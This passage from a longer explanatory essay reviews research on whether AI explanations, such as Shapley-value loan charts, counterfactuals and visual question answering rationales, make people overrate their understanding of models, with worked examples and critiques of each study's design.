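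A defender of the 2002 account can reply that policies do have causal mechanisms. A tax changes how much of their wages people keep, which may change how much they work. On this view, policies belong with zippers and tides, and asking for an explanation exposes the part people know least about. The comparison in Fernbach and colleagues' study supports this, because listing reasons for a preference didn't produce the fall in ratings. But the category then becomes very broad, because film plots and nearly anything people argue about have causes and effects.

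Meyers did find an illusion for familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result. If that finding holds up, the contrast between mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge depends largely on procedures and facts. Roeder reports a simpler distinction, with the illusion appearing for difficult explanations but not for easy ones. Most adults can explain how to cook pasta without getting stuck, so they have no failure to react to. The 2002 contrast might then show that people lose confidence when a task goes badly, whatever kind of knowledge it requires. Difficulty and causal complexity tend to go together, so separating their effects would require testing hard procedures, such as folding a complicated paper figure, and easy mechanisms, such as a pair of scissors.

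One of Meyers's later experiments complicates both accounts of the spread. When he added common procedures to his earlier design, participants showed no illusion. Ratings for mechanisms should still have fallen if illusions about mechanisms are linked to one another, and all the ratings should have fallen if people are overconfident about everything. Perhaps the easy procedures reassured people about their knowledge in general, but that is a guess made after seeing the result.

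In recent work, Wilson and Marsh preregistered their experiment and Meyers preregistered all six of his, recording their plans before they collected data. Neither project is a large registered replication, in which several laboratories agree in advance to repeat the original procedure and publish whatever they find. Both changed the procedure to answer new questions, so their results don't provide a precise new estimate of the original effect.

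### Control groups in studies of AI

The same problem arises when researchers ask people to rate their understanding of an AI model, write out how it works, and rate it again. Suppose 100 loan officers do this for the bank's model, and their average rating falls from 5.0 to 4.6. If a comparable group copies out a page of text instead and its average falls from 5.0 to 4.8, half of the apparent illusion came from answering the question twice. Some of the other half may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than doubt about this model. Researchers could check by having the officers also rate their understanding of something unrelated, such as a zipper, before and after they write the explanation.

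To test whether explanations enlarge the illusion, a researcher would show feature attributions to one of two groups of officers, then ask both groups to write out how the model works. Rating twice should lower both groups' ratings by roughly the same amount, so its effect would mostly cancel out when the researcher compares how far each group's ratings fell. Without the group that saw no attributions, the researcher would count the effect of rating twice as part of the illusion.

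## Loan predictions explained with Shapley values

Several researchers had speculated that explanations of AI models might produce an illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic test. They adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure, replacing zippers and speedometers with a model that predicts whether borrowers will miss loan payments. The study came out more than a year before ChatGPT and tested explanations of a small model that used tabular data, not a chatbot. The model's predictions were explained with feature attributions based on Shapley values, which are still among the most common kinds of explanation.

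### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings fairly when some players achieve more together than apart. In a loan model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between one applicant's predicted risk and a base risk.

Suppose a model predicts a 32 per cent risk of default for an applicant with good credit and a salaried job, and we use that prediction as the base. (SHAP, the software that Chromik and colleagues used, starts from the average prediction over all applicants, which makes the arithmetic longer but doesn't change the idea.) Bad credit alone raises the risk to 52 per cent, and self-employment alone leaves it at 32 per cent. An applicant with both has a risk of 72 per cent, because in this model self-employment raises the risk only for people with bad credit.

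Her risk is 40 points above the base, and the method divides those points between the two features. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first, so the method calculates its contribution in both orders and averages the two.

| Order | Bad credit adds | Self-employment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad credit first | 52 − 32 = 20 | 72 − 52 = 20 |
| Self-employment first | 72 − 32 = 40 | 32 − 32 = 0 |
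| Average (the Shapley value) | 30 | 10 |

The same rule works for any number of features, though seven features can come in 5,040 orders. In each order, feature *i* adds v(S with *i*) − v(S), where S is the set of features that came before *i* and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that difference over all the orders. The values always add up to the gap, here 30 + 10 = 40, and a feature that never changes the prediction gets zero.

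These attributions are correct but easy to misread. Self-employment gets 10 points, but it adds 20 points to the risk for people with bad credit and nothing for people with good credit. If the applicant took a salaried job, someone who had read her attributions would probably subtract 10 points and expect a risk of 62 per cent, but the model would predict 52. If she repaired her credit instead, the reader would expect 42 per cent and the model would predict 32.

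Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The attributions could be shown as coloured cells in a table of applicants, with darker red for a larger increase in risk. This applicant's row would have a dark red cell for credit and a pale red one for employment. A simpler model that always added 30 points for bad credit and 10 for self-employment would produce the same two cells, so nobody could tell from her row which model the bank was using. A reader would have to find a self-employed applicant with good credit, notice that the employment cell in that row has no colour, and work out why. This gets harder with more features, because any two rows will usually differ in several columns.

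Chromik and colleagues expected people to overlook interactions between features for much the same reason that people overestimate how well they understand a toilet. Someone who knows which features the model uses, and how they affected the predictions for a few borrowers, may feel that she knows how the model makes all its predictions.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking whether interactions matter much for a given model by training a generalized additive model (GAM) on the same data. In its basic form, a GAM adds up a separate effect for each feature and so leaves out interactions. If the GAM is as accurate as the black box, people can generally trust the Shapley values for that data; otherwise, the values are probably not a sufficient explanation. In the invented case, a GAM that was right about each feature alone would predict 32 + 20 + 0 = 52 per cent for the applicant with both,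 which is 20 points too low.

### Sixteen loan requests and five ratings

The participants played private lenders on a fictional website where people lend money to one another. Beside each loan request, the site showed an "AI-based" prediction of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment.

The predictions came from a real model, a random forest that Chromik and colleagues had trained on a public set of 614 loan requests. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a sort of flow chart that checks the applicant's features and ends in a verdict. A person can follow one tree, but this forest had 100, each built from a random selection of features. To make the task easier, the researchers gave the model only seven features, including credit history, self-employment and number of dependents. Five of them had two possible values, one had three and one had four, so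 the model could distinguish at most 384 kinds of applicant. That number is small by the field's standards, but far more than anyone could memorize in ten minutes.

The explanations appeared in a table of 16 loan requests, one to a row. Red cells showed features that raised the borrower's risk above the base of 32 per cent, and blue cells showed features that lowered it. Larger effects had stronger colours, and participants could hover over a cell for the exact number. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 points. Participants could also sort the table, load another 16 requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model would predict, which gave them a way to discover interactions between features.

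Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7, using the researchers' descriptions of 1, 4 and 7. A 1 meant they could name the features and what the model predicts. A 4 meant they understood which features matter more than others. A 7 meant they understood how much each value of each feature matters and how features interact.

Participants gave a new rating after each of these tasks:

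1. They looked at 16 loan requests with predictions but no explanations, for about five minutes.
2. They explored the coloured table for up to ten minutes.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions.
4. They answered eight questions about what the model would predict.
5. They saw their answers next to the model's, with their total score and the Shapley values for each loan.

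Chromik and colleagues ran the procedure twice. In the online study, 107 people recruited through the website Prolific did all five tasks on their own. In the moderated study, 40 people from a university mailing list worked through tasks 2 to 5 on a video call while a researcher watched. The average ratings were:

| When people rated their understanding | Online (107 people) | Moderated (40 people) |
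|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the prediction test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

### Where the ratings rose and fell

The online participants rated their understanding 0.42 points higher after seeing the explanations, and 53 of the 107 raised their rating by at least a point. This is evidence that the explanations made people feel they understood more. But everyone saw the plain table before the coloured one, so some of the rise may have come from spending longer with the loans or from trying out invented applicants.

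The two ratings may also not be fully comparable. *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss AI using explanations, found that people tend to rate their understanding relative to the information in front of them. Someone looking at a plain table may give herself 4 because she has understood most of the little it shows. After seeing the coloured table, she may have learned more but still give herself 4, because she can now see how much she hasn't understood. The fixed meanings of 1, 4 and 7 should have reduced this problem, but probably didn't remove it.

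Writing an explanation lowered ratings much more in the moderated study than in the online one. The moderated group's average fell by 0.65 points, and 19 of the 40 people lowered their rating. The online group's average fell by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Ratings fell about as much in the experiments on household devices when people merely copied out a text. Chromik and colleagues think the moderated group put in more effort. Its members spent an average of 10.9 minutes writing, compared with 6.7 minutes online, and had explored the table for more than twice as long. But the two groups came from different places, and only the moderated group had a researcher watching, which may have made people more modest.

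The prediction test didn't lower the average self-rating in either group. This is perhaps the study's most useful finding, because people got roughly a third of the questions right and, like the participants in Lawson's bicycle study, apparently didn't notice how badly they were doing.

Online, nearly all of the drop in ratings came when people saw their scores. The average fell by about a point, and 72 of the 107 participants lowered their rating. Some did so even after getting five of the eight questions right, presumably because they had expected to do better. Most of the online participants discovered the gaps in their knowledge by having their answers marked, whereas participants in 2002 discovered theirs by trying to explain something. People who use an AI model at work are rarely tested on how well they can predict it.

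The online group also rated its understanding 0.69 points lower at the end than before it saw any explanations. If the final ratings are accurate, people were already overrating their understanding when they had seen only a table of predictions, and the explanations added to that illusion. But the final ratings could be too low, since people may overreact to a bad mark.

### What the test scores leave open

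Six of the eight questions described a loan request and asked which of five ranges the model's prediction fell into, from 0–20 per cent up to 81–100 per cent. The other two showed three requests and asked which had the highest or the lowest predicted risk. Someone guessing at random would get one in five of the first kind right and one in three of the second kind:

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.2 + 0.67 ≈ 1.87

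The online participants averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated participants 2.85. Both averages were significantly better than guessing, but by only about one question. Participants' answers were also closer to the correct range than guesses would be. On average, they were 1.22 ranges away online and 1.07 in the moderated study, compared with 1.7 for guessing. The online group did slightly worse but was more confident in its answers.

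The test was crude because it had only eight questions. The model's predictions for the six single loans were 0, 11, 29, 68, 69 and 100 per cent, so a person who chose "0–20 per cent" every time and guessed on the other two questions would also average about 2.67. This shows that a score of 2.66 could come from very little knowledge of the model, though it isn't a fair standard for the participants, who didn't know how the researchers had picked the loans.

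The test also required more than most people had claimed to know. Someone who chose a rating of 4 claimed only to know which features mattered most, and could be right about that without knowing whether a particular borrower's risk was 35 or 45 per cent. So an average rating of 4.75 and an average score of 2.66 don't contradict each other outright. The better evidence that people overrated themselves is that most of them thought so after seeing their results.

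Every participant saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped. Testing that would have required a group that saw only the plain table. If that group had averaged 1.9 correct answers, the explanations would have taught people something, and the rise in ratings might have been partly justified. If it had averaged 2.7, the rise would have been unjustified. The score for random guessing can't replace this group's score, because people could probably infer from 16 predictions without any colours that bad credit goes with high risk.

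Later papers have cited the study for more than it showed. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites it as showing that users feel they understand a model after an explanation but perform poorly when they have to predict it. That is true, but it leaves out that users did better than guessing and that the study had no comparison group, so a reader could easily conclude that the explanations had failed. Rong and colleagues write that asking users to apply their understanding consistently lowers their ratings. But in both studies, the average rating rose slightly after the prediction test, in which people applied their understanding. It fell after they saw their scores and, in the moderated study, after they wrote an explanation.

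### What people did with the coloured table

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest why the scores were low. They scanned the columns for patterns and tested their ideas against rows that looked odd. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of anything else, then loaded more loans and found a row that broke this rule. Another noticed a cell with an unusually strong colour and realized that the features must interact.

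All six worked out from the table that there were interactions, but they had difficulty judging how much these mattered. Some remembered a fragment such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected those cases. Some assumed that each additional dependent would push the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when this didn't happen. They understood individual rows reasonably well but couldn't tell which were typical, so they struggled to get from local explanations to global understanding.

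Six people are too few to show how common these mistakes are. They may also have been more careful than most because a researcher was listening.

### Displays that people find confusing

Shapley values don't always make people feel they understand a model. Chromik and colleagues designed their table to be easier to read than SHAP's charts. The survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a study in which non-experts found SHAP explanations of German credit data complex and hard to understand, though informative once they had grasped them.

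Experts can be wary too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One called a SHAP plot "uninformative", another found it too difficult, and two thought it might mislead people, though one said it helped in understanding the model. People who find a chart baffling have less reason to overrate what they learned from it, so a clearer chart may leave more room for an illusion of understanding.

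Designers are now making these displays clearer, but they often judge the results only by how well people feel they understand them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explained AI models, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding by about 0.35 points and of trust by about 0.26. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which also adds generated text to SHAP charts, reports that people rated the chart with text most understandable and a bare prediction least. It describes this as better comprehension, although the survey asked only how understandable people found what they saw. In both studies, the text may well have taught people something, but their ratings would look the same if it had only made them more comfortable.

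### Data scientists and charts they took at face value

We might expect training to protect people from these mistakes. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company, five of whom used SHAP and six a GAM with its own charts. Each answered questions about a model that predicted from US census records whether a person had earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

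The researchers had built six common problems into the task, most of them faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a sudden spike at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists noticed anything wrong with the spike. One who saw it wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave them credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

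Those two numbers measure different things, so they look worse together than they should. A person can read a chart correctly without suspecting somebody has tampered with the data behind it. A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists tested chart reading more directly by asking what the axes meant. For the charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6 per cent accurately described the axis showing the scores, and another 16.4 per cent were partly right. More than half didn't understand it at all, and many of those thought the scores were the model's predictions.

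Some people in the survey also saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were as confident that these explanations were reasonable as other people were about the real ones. But they were less confident that the model itself was reasonable, so they hadn't accepted everything they saw.

Data scientists who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to correctly answer more of the questions about reading them. The correlation was 0.49, at the upper end of what Lawson found for bicycles. Such a correlation can exist even if nearly everyone is overconfident, because it means only that people who rated their understanding higher tended to know more.

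Everyone in both parts of this research had charts to look at, so, like the loan study, it had no comparison group without them. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included one in a preregistered experiment on 119 people with machine learning experience. One group analysed the data and the model without any interpretability tools. Compared with that group, people who had static charts from SHAP or a GAM spent about a fifth as long on the task, and their answers were 17 per cent less accurate. Interactive tools didn't solve the problem, and people found that they took more effort.

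According to *Interpretability Gone Bad*, this happens because people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. Its example is a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*. Asked what would change the prediction for a 37-year-old passenger from survival to death, someone might suggest making the passenger 70, since older people were less likely to survive. This is plausible but wrong, because the passenger was travelling first class. Assuming that self-employment raises everyone's risk by 10 points is the same kind of mistake.

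That experiment is stronger evidence than the loan study that explanations can fail to improve understanding, at least for professionals doing this kind of task. Lower accuracy alone doesn't show that people overestimated their understanding, since those who did worse might also have felt less sure of themselves. But in the exploratory results, accurate answers tended to go with lower confidence and more scepticism, which suggests the opposite.

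Professionals did much better in a smaller, later study. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists explore the *Titanic* data with SHAP, then gave them ten multiple-choice questions on interpreting the model's outputs. The 11 novices got 80.9 per cent right and the 12 experts 74.2 per cent, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7, which isn't obviously too high given their scores. Participants could write their own code to check an answer, and the questions didn't depend on spotting planted faults. Naqvi and colleagues think the novices did well because they had gone through all the charts, while the experts used them selectively to check their own ideas. They also warn that novices who let the charts guide them risk relying on them too much.

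## Rated and tested understanding across types of explanation

The loan study tested only one type of explanation, so its results might reflect a weakness of Shapley values rather than of explanations in general. Perhaps some types teach people how a model behaves, while others only make them feel that they know. Researchers can test this by showing different types to different groups.

### Four groups with the same refused loan

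John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, ran this kind of experiment with 400 French adults, 100 in each group. They imagined that they had asked a bank for €1,500 over 26 months and that an AI algorithm had refused. Everyone learned which six features the algorithm used, such as the length of the loan and years in employment. One group learned nothing more. The others each saw one type of explanation:

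- A points table gave the algorithm's complete scoring rule. The applicant had 201 points and needed more than 210.
- A Shapley chart had green bars for features that had helped the application and red bars for features that had hurt it.
- Two counterfactuals stated that the algorithm would have accepted a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one lasting less than 12 months.

People then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they understood the algorithm, that they could change their request to get the loan, and that they could predict the algorithm's output for another request. Two multiple-choice questions tested each claim, so each score runs from 0 to 2.

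| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley chart | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the algorithm: rating | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding the algorithm: test | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Changing the outcome: rating | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Changing the outcome: test | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting other requests: rating | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
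| Predicting other requests: test | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The points table raised every rating and every test score. The Shapley chart made people about half a point more confident that they could change the outcome, but hardly any better at saying how. John-Mathews has a plausible explanation for this inflation, which is that a red bar beside a feature shows the applicant that its current value hurt her, but not what any other value would do.

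One of the two questions about changing the outcome also had a surprising answer. The applicant would improve her chances by asking for €3,500 rather than €1,000, because the model gives 52 points for a loan of that size and only 43 for the one she requested. Most people would probably guess that a smaller loan is easier to get, so the question is a good test of whether they learned something about the model. This unexpected answer may also have made the Shapley chart look less useful than it would with a more ordinary model.

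The counterfactuals contained the answers to both questions, but people who saw them averaged only 1.05 out of 2. Some may not have believed that asking for more money would help.

People who saw the counterfactuals felt better able to predict the algorithm's response to other requests than people who saw no explanation, but they did worse on the test. The questions were about owning life insurance instead of a car and having more past loans approved, neither of which appeared in the counterfactuals. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew people's attention to the size and length of the loan and away from everything else, and warns that a company could use them to hide information.

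That result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. It comes from two questions and is one of 18 comparisons with the group that saw no explanation, so a *p*-value of 0.02 isn't very strong evidence. The average scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from "I don't know", which was always an option. If the counterfactuals made more people admit they didn't know, their scores would fall even if nobody was misled, although this would fit poorly with their higher ratings.

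The test scores mostly depend on which explanation contained the answers. People who saw the Shapley chart did best on the questions about understanding, but these were about whether two features had worked for or against the applicant, which the chart's colours showed. People who saw the points table had to notice that her instalment rate earned 36 points when a slightly lower one would have earned 39. Similarly, only the table gave the points for life insurance. The ratings depended much less on what the explanations contained. People became more confident about predicting other requests after seeing any of the three explanations, even though only the points table contained much information about those requests.

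The points table had another advantage, because it explained a simpler model. John-Mathews used a logistic regression for the table and a small neural network for the other two explanations. The two models were about equally accurate overall, and John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both gave the same Shapley explanation. The experiment still can't separate the effect of the format from that of the model, though a bank can only publish a complete points table if its model is simple enough to have one.

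### Conclusions that go beyond the explanation

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested correct reading and unsupported conclusions separately with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Half worked with a decision tree and half with a logistic regression, each of which predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). Both models are simple enough to inspect, so the researchers could make sure every explanation was accurate.

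Each participant saw four formats. A feature importance chart showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall. A decision surface mapped how one person's prediction would change as two of the measurements varied and the rest stayed fixed. A counterfactual gave a change in two measurements that would reverse the prediction. The model architecture format showed the tree or equation itself.

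For each format, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. One statement about the importance chart was that the model used only three measurements and ignored insulin. The chart showed that this was true. The other was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk. The correct response was "cannot infer", because the bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Participants who answered "true" may have relied on what they already knew about diabetes.

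| Format | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the regression that Xuan and colleagues report. Random guessing among three options would be correct 33 per cent of the time, so for three of the formats people did worse than chance at recognizing that the explanation didn't contain the answer. They may have expected quiz statements to be either true or false.

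People rated the decision surface easiest to understand, followed by the importance chart, the counterfactual and, a long way behind, the model architecture. The two formats rated easiest also led to the most unsupported conclusions. Many people concluded from the decision surface that the two measurements on the map were the most influential of the seven, but the researchers had picked them at random from those the model used.

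Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that people miss the limits of an explanation when it is easy to understand. People recognized the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of any other format. But they found the model architecture hardest to understand and did not recognize its limits significantly more often than those of the two easiest formats, so an explanation can evidently be both confusing and misleading.

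Confusion probably isn't the main reason for the counterfactuals' good result. Someone baffled by a counterfactual might choose "cannot infer" because she has no idea, and the researchers would count her as having recognized its limits. But when they checked whether unsure people chose that answer more often, participants with low confidence did so 1.95 times in eight on average, compared with 1.88 times for everyone.

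People were only slightly less confident about the second kind of statement, though they were right far less often. For statements about what the explanation contained, their confidence averaged 72 on a scale from 0 to 100 and they were right about 64 per cent of the time, so their calibration was fairly good. For statements about what it left out, their confidence averaged 67 but they were right only about 28 per cent of the time, so their calibration was very poor.

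This is evidence of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the explanations increased it, because nobody judged the model without an explanation. People also rated how easy each explanation was to understand, and a person can find a chart easy without claiming to understand the model behind it. Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing formats that each supply what the other lacks, such as a decision surface with an importance chart, but they didn't test any pairs.

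### Learning more without feeling it

Tested understanding can also improve when rated understanding does not. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019), people who saw a model's workings did better on a test but did not rate their understanding any higher. The 199 participants studied an algorithm that used 15 attributes to sort applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept.

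A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the algorithm's decisions. Two of those groups also saw a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to a score and where the cut-offs lay. Some people could change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision, while others could only scroll through fixed profiles.

Everyone answered 12 questions about the algorithm and could earn a bonus for right answers. For three of the questions, the researchers hid the attributes' names and asked what effect raising each attribute would have, so that people couldn't answer by assuming that higher grades help.

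| What people saw | Right answers out of 12 | Rating of own understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.63 | 4.70 |
| Fixed profiles | 5.18 | 4.98 |
| Fixed profiles with chart | 5.97 | 5.00 |
| Adjustable profiles | 6.94 | 5.34 |
| Adjustable profiles with chart | 7.50 | 5.39 |

Adding the chart improved scores by 0.79 answers for fixed profiles and 0.56 for adjustable ones. Cheng and colleagues report a larger benefit of 1.09 answers, apparently because their calculation combines the control group with the people who saw fixed profiles and no chart. With only about 40 people in each group, even the smaller figures are uncertain. The chart barely changed ratings, so there is no sign that it inflated anyone's sense of understanding.

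Being able to change the profiles helped much more, and people seem to have noticed, since their ratings rose along with their scores. The control group spent about five minutes, and the groups with adjustable profiles spent five to seven minutes longer.

Cheng and colleagues offer two reasons why the chart didn't make people feel they understood more. It may have shown them how complicated the model was, or it may have taken enough extra effort to lower their confidence. Both reasons would help explain why John-Mathews's points table did raise felt understanding, by 0.84 points, because his model, also a simple sum, had six features instead of 15.

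### A mixed record

Counterfactuals and feature attributions sometimes help people understand a model. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the model's, and then made a final one. Some also saw one of four types of explanation. At the end, everyone rated their understanding of the model and answered questions that tested it.

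Rong and colleagues report that counterfactual and feature-importance explanations improved both test results and felt understanding. For a third type, which shows people similar cases, they report only a rise in felt understanding. This hints that similar cases may inflate people's sense of how much they understand, but one line in a survey is weak evidence.

The effects of the explanations differed a great deal between the two tasks. In Wang and Yin's pilot study, 83 per cent of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Someone with ideas about why people reoffend can compare an explanation with them, but someone who knows nothing about spruce has nothing to compare it with. Prior knowledge could also mislead people, as it probably did when John-Mathews asked about the size of the loan.

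Of the papers Rong and colleagues surveyed, eight found that some explanation raised felt understanding and three did not. For actual understanding, eight found an improvement and seven found no improvement or a decline. Four papers are in both of these last two groups because their results depended on the explanation, the data or the test. For example, *Evaluating Explainable AI* found that LIME, a feature attribution method, helped people predict a model's outputs for tabular data but not for text. In another study, maps of the important parts of an image helped people notice that a model was biased but didn't help them predict when it would fail.

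Counting papers this way is crude because a small study that misses a real benefit counts against explanations as much as a large one that finds no benefit. Still, a type of explanation that helps with one task but not another can't have a fixed tendency to inform or reassure.

### What seems to decide the outcome

People do best on a test when the explanation contains the information being tested, but they often can't tell when that information is missing.

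Some models also make it easier to learn from a few cases. In Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, each attribute contributed separately to the score, so people who raised one applicant's test results and saw the decision change also learned something about other applicants. Chromik and colleagues also let people invent applicants, but their random forest had interactions between features, and people's predictions were only slightly better than guesses. The two studies used different tests, so their results can be compared only loosely. Xuan and colleagues compared two models directly and found that people were better at recognizing what explanations left out for the logistic regression than for the decision tree. People may have been less careful with the tree because it looks simpler than an equation.

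Felt understanding seems to depend more on the format. It tends to rise when people can follow what is on the screen, and may not rise when there is a lot to take in, even if they learn from it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, ratings matched scores best when people could try things out. Interactivity won't always be enough, since interactive tools didn't solve the problem for the professionals Kaur and colleagues studied in 2024.

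It therefore makes sense to match the explanation to its purpose. A woman who wants to reapply for a loan may need only an accurate counterfactual. If she wants to tell her brother whether the bank would lend to him, she needs the points table.

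## A visual question answering system that could not see colour

Most of the models described so far worked as their makers intended. Researchers can also break a model on purpose and see whether explanations help people find the fault. Because they know exactly what is wrong with the model, they know what people should learn from a good explanation.

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) removed the colour from pictures that an AI system had to answer questions about, which created a defect that should be easy to spot.

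### Colour pictures for people, grey ones for the system

In visual question answering, a system receives a picture and a question in ordinary language, such as "What season is it?", and returns an answer. The three systems in this study also generated a short explanation in words. Half of the test items used photographs of everyday scenes, and the rest used computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects that differed in size, shape, colour and material.

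The systems had learned to explain from example explanations, some written by people. This training teaches a system to produce explanations that resemble the examples, but it doesn't guarantee that they are faithful to how the system reached its answer. One of the systems, NLX-GPT, generates the answer and explanation together as a single sentence.

All three systems had been trained on colour pictures. For the test, the researchers gave them some pictures in colour and others in greyscale, as if a camera sensor had broken. Participants always saw the picture in colour and didn't know about the manipulation. The researchers used only questions that a system answered correctly from the colour picture and wrongly from the grey one, so they could attribute the mistakes to the missing colour.

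The 160 participants were native English speakers with normal colour vision. Half saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. Each person judged 32 of the 128 items. For each, they said whether the answer was correct, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the system recognized colours, shapes and materials, understood the general scene, and was competent overall.

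People can't tell from a wrong answer which of these abilities has failed. An informative explanation should have let them work out that the problem was colour. They should then have rated the system's ability with colour lower than people who saw no explanation did, or at least no higher. They had no such reason to lower their ratings for shapes and materials, since a grey picture still shows both.

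### What happened to the ratings

The averages below combine the four pairings of system and picture type.

| What people rated | Grey input, answer only | Grey input, with explanation | Colour input, answer only | Colour input, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Recognizes materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
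| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the system received a grey picture, people who saw explanations gave it higher ratings for everything, including colour. Their rating for colour was 0.46 points higher, when it should have been lower or unchanged.

The explanations hadn't persuaded people that the answers were right. For the grey pictures, people called the answer wrong 88 per cent of the time without explanations and 90 per cent with them. Those who saw the explanations also noticed that they didn't fit the pictures, rating the fit at only about 1.8 out of 5. Yet they credited the system with more ability than did people who had seen only its wrong answers.

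The higher rating for colour was clearly a mistake, but some of the other increases may have been justified. Without explanations, the rating for shapes was 4.44 when the system had received a colour picture and 2.18 when it had received a grey one, although the shapes were still visible. People seem to have marked the system down for everything once they saw a wrong answer. If the system then correctly mentions a metal cube in the picture, a higher rating for shapes and materials is reasonable. Sieker and colleagues had predicted that explanations would raise ratings of overall competence for this reason.

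Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs, but their results for colour pictures don't support this. With those pictures, explanations barely changed the ratings of particular abilities and lowered the rating of overall competence from 4.48 to 4.29. The researchers cite this drop as further support, although their conclusion would require a rise. The drop came mostly from one system, PJ-X, which gave poorer explanations than the others. Ratings this close to 5 also had little room to rise. The study is therefore evidence that explanations raised people's opinion of systems that had just given a wrong answer.

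### Green trees in autumn

One item pairs a photograph of trees and green grass with the question "What season is it?" Given the colour version, NLX-GPT answered "summer", with the explanation that the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. Given the grey version, it answered "fall", "because the trees are green and the grass is dry".

A participant who got the second answer could see from the photograph that it was wrong. But the explanation correctly describes the trees as green, so she would have some reason to think the system could see colour. It also describes a green lawn as dry, which could mean that the system has trouble with either colour or grass.

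The best clue is that green trees are a poor reason to answer "fall". A careful reader could suspect that the stated reason hadn't produced the answer, and that the system wrote "green" only because the word often appears with "trees". But she would already have to be quite suspicious to infer this from one item.

Sieker and colleagues also think the systems guessed colours from the question or the context. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, show how this could happen. They studied vision encoders, the part of such a system that turns a picture into numbers. A simple classifier, given an encoder's numbers for a grey picture, could pick the object's usual colour from ten options up to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for always naming the most common colour. So a grey photograph of a banana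 can give a system much of what it needs to write "yellow".

The computer-drawn scenes gave people a better chance. One question was whether a picture had more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. Given the grey version, NLX-GPT answered "yes" and listed a large yellow shiny cylinder, two metal spheres and a metal cube. The picture contained no large yellow shiny objects, so a participant could see that the system had got a colour wrong. But she could also see that one cylinder isn't more than three metal things, and might blame the counting instead.

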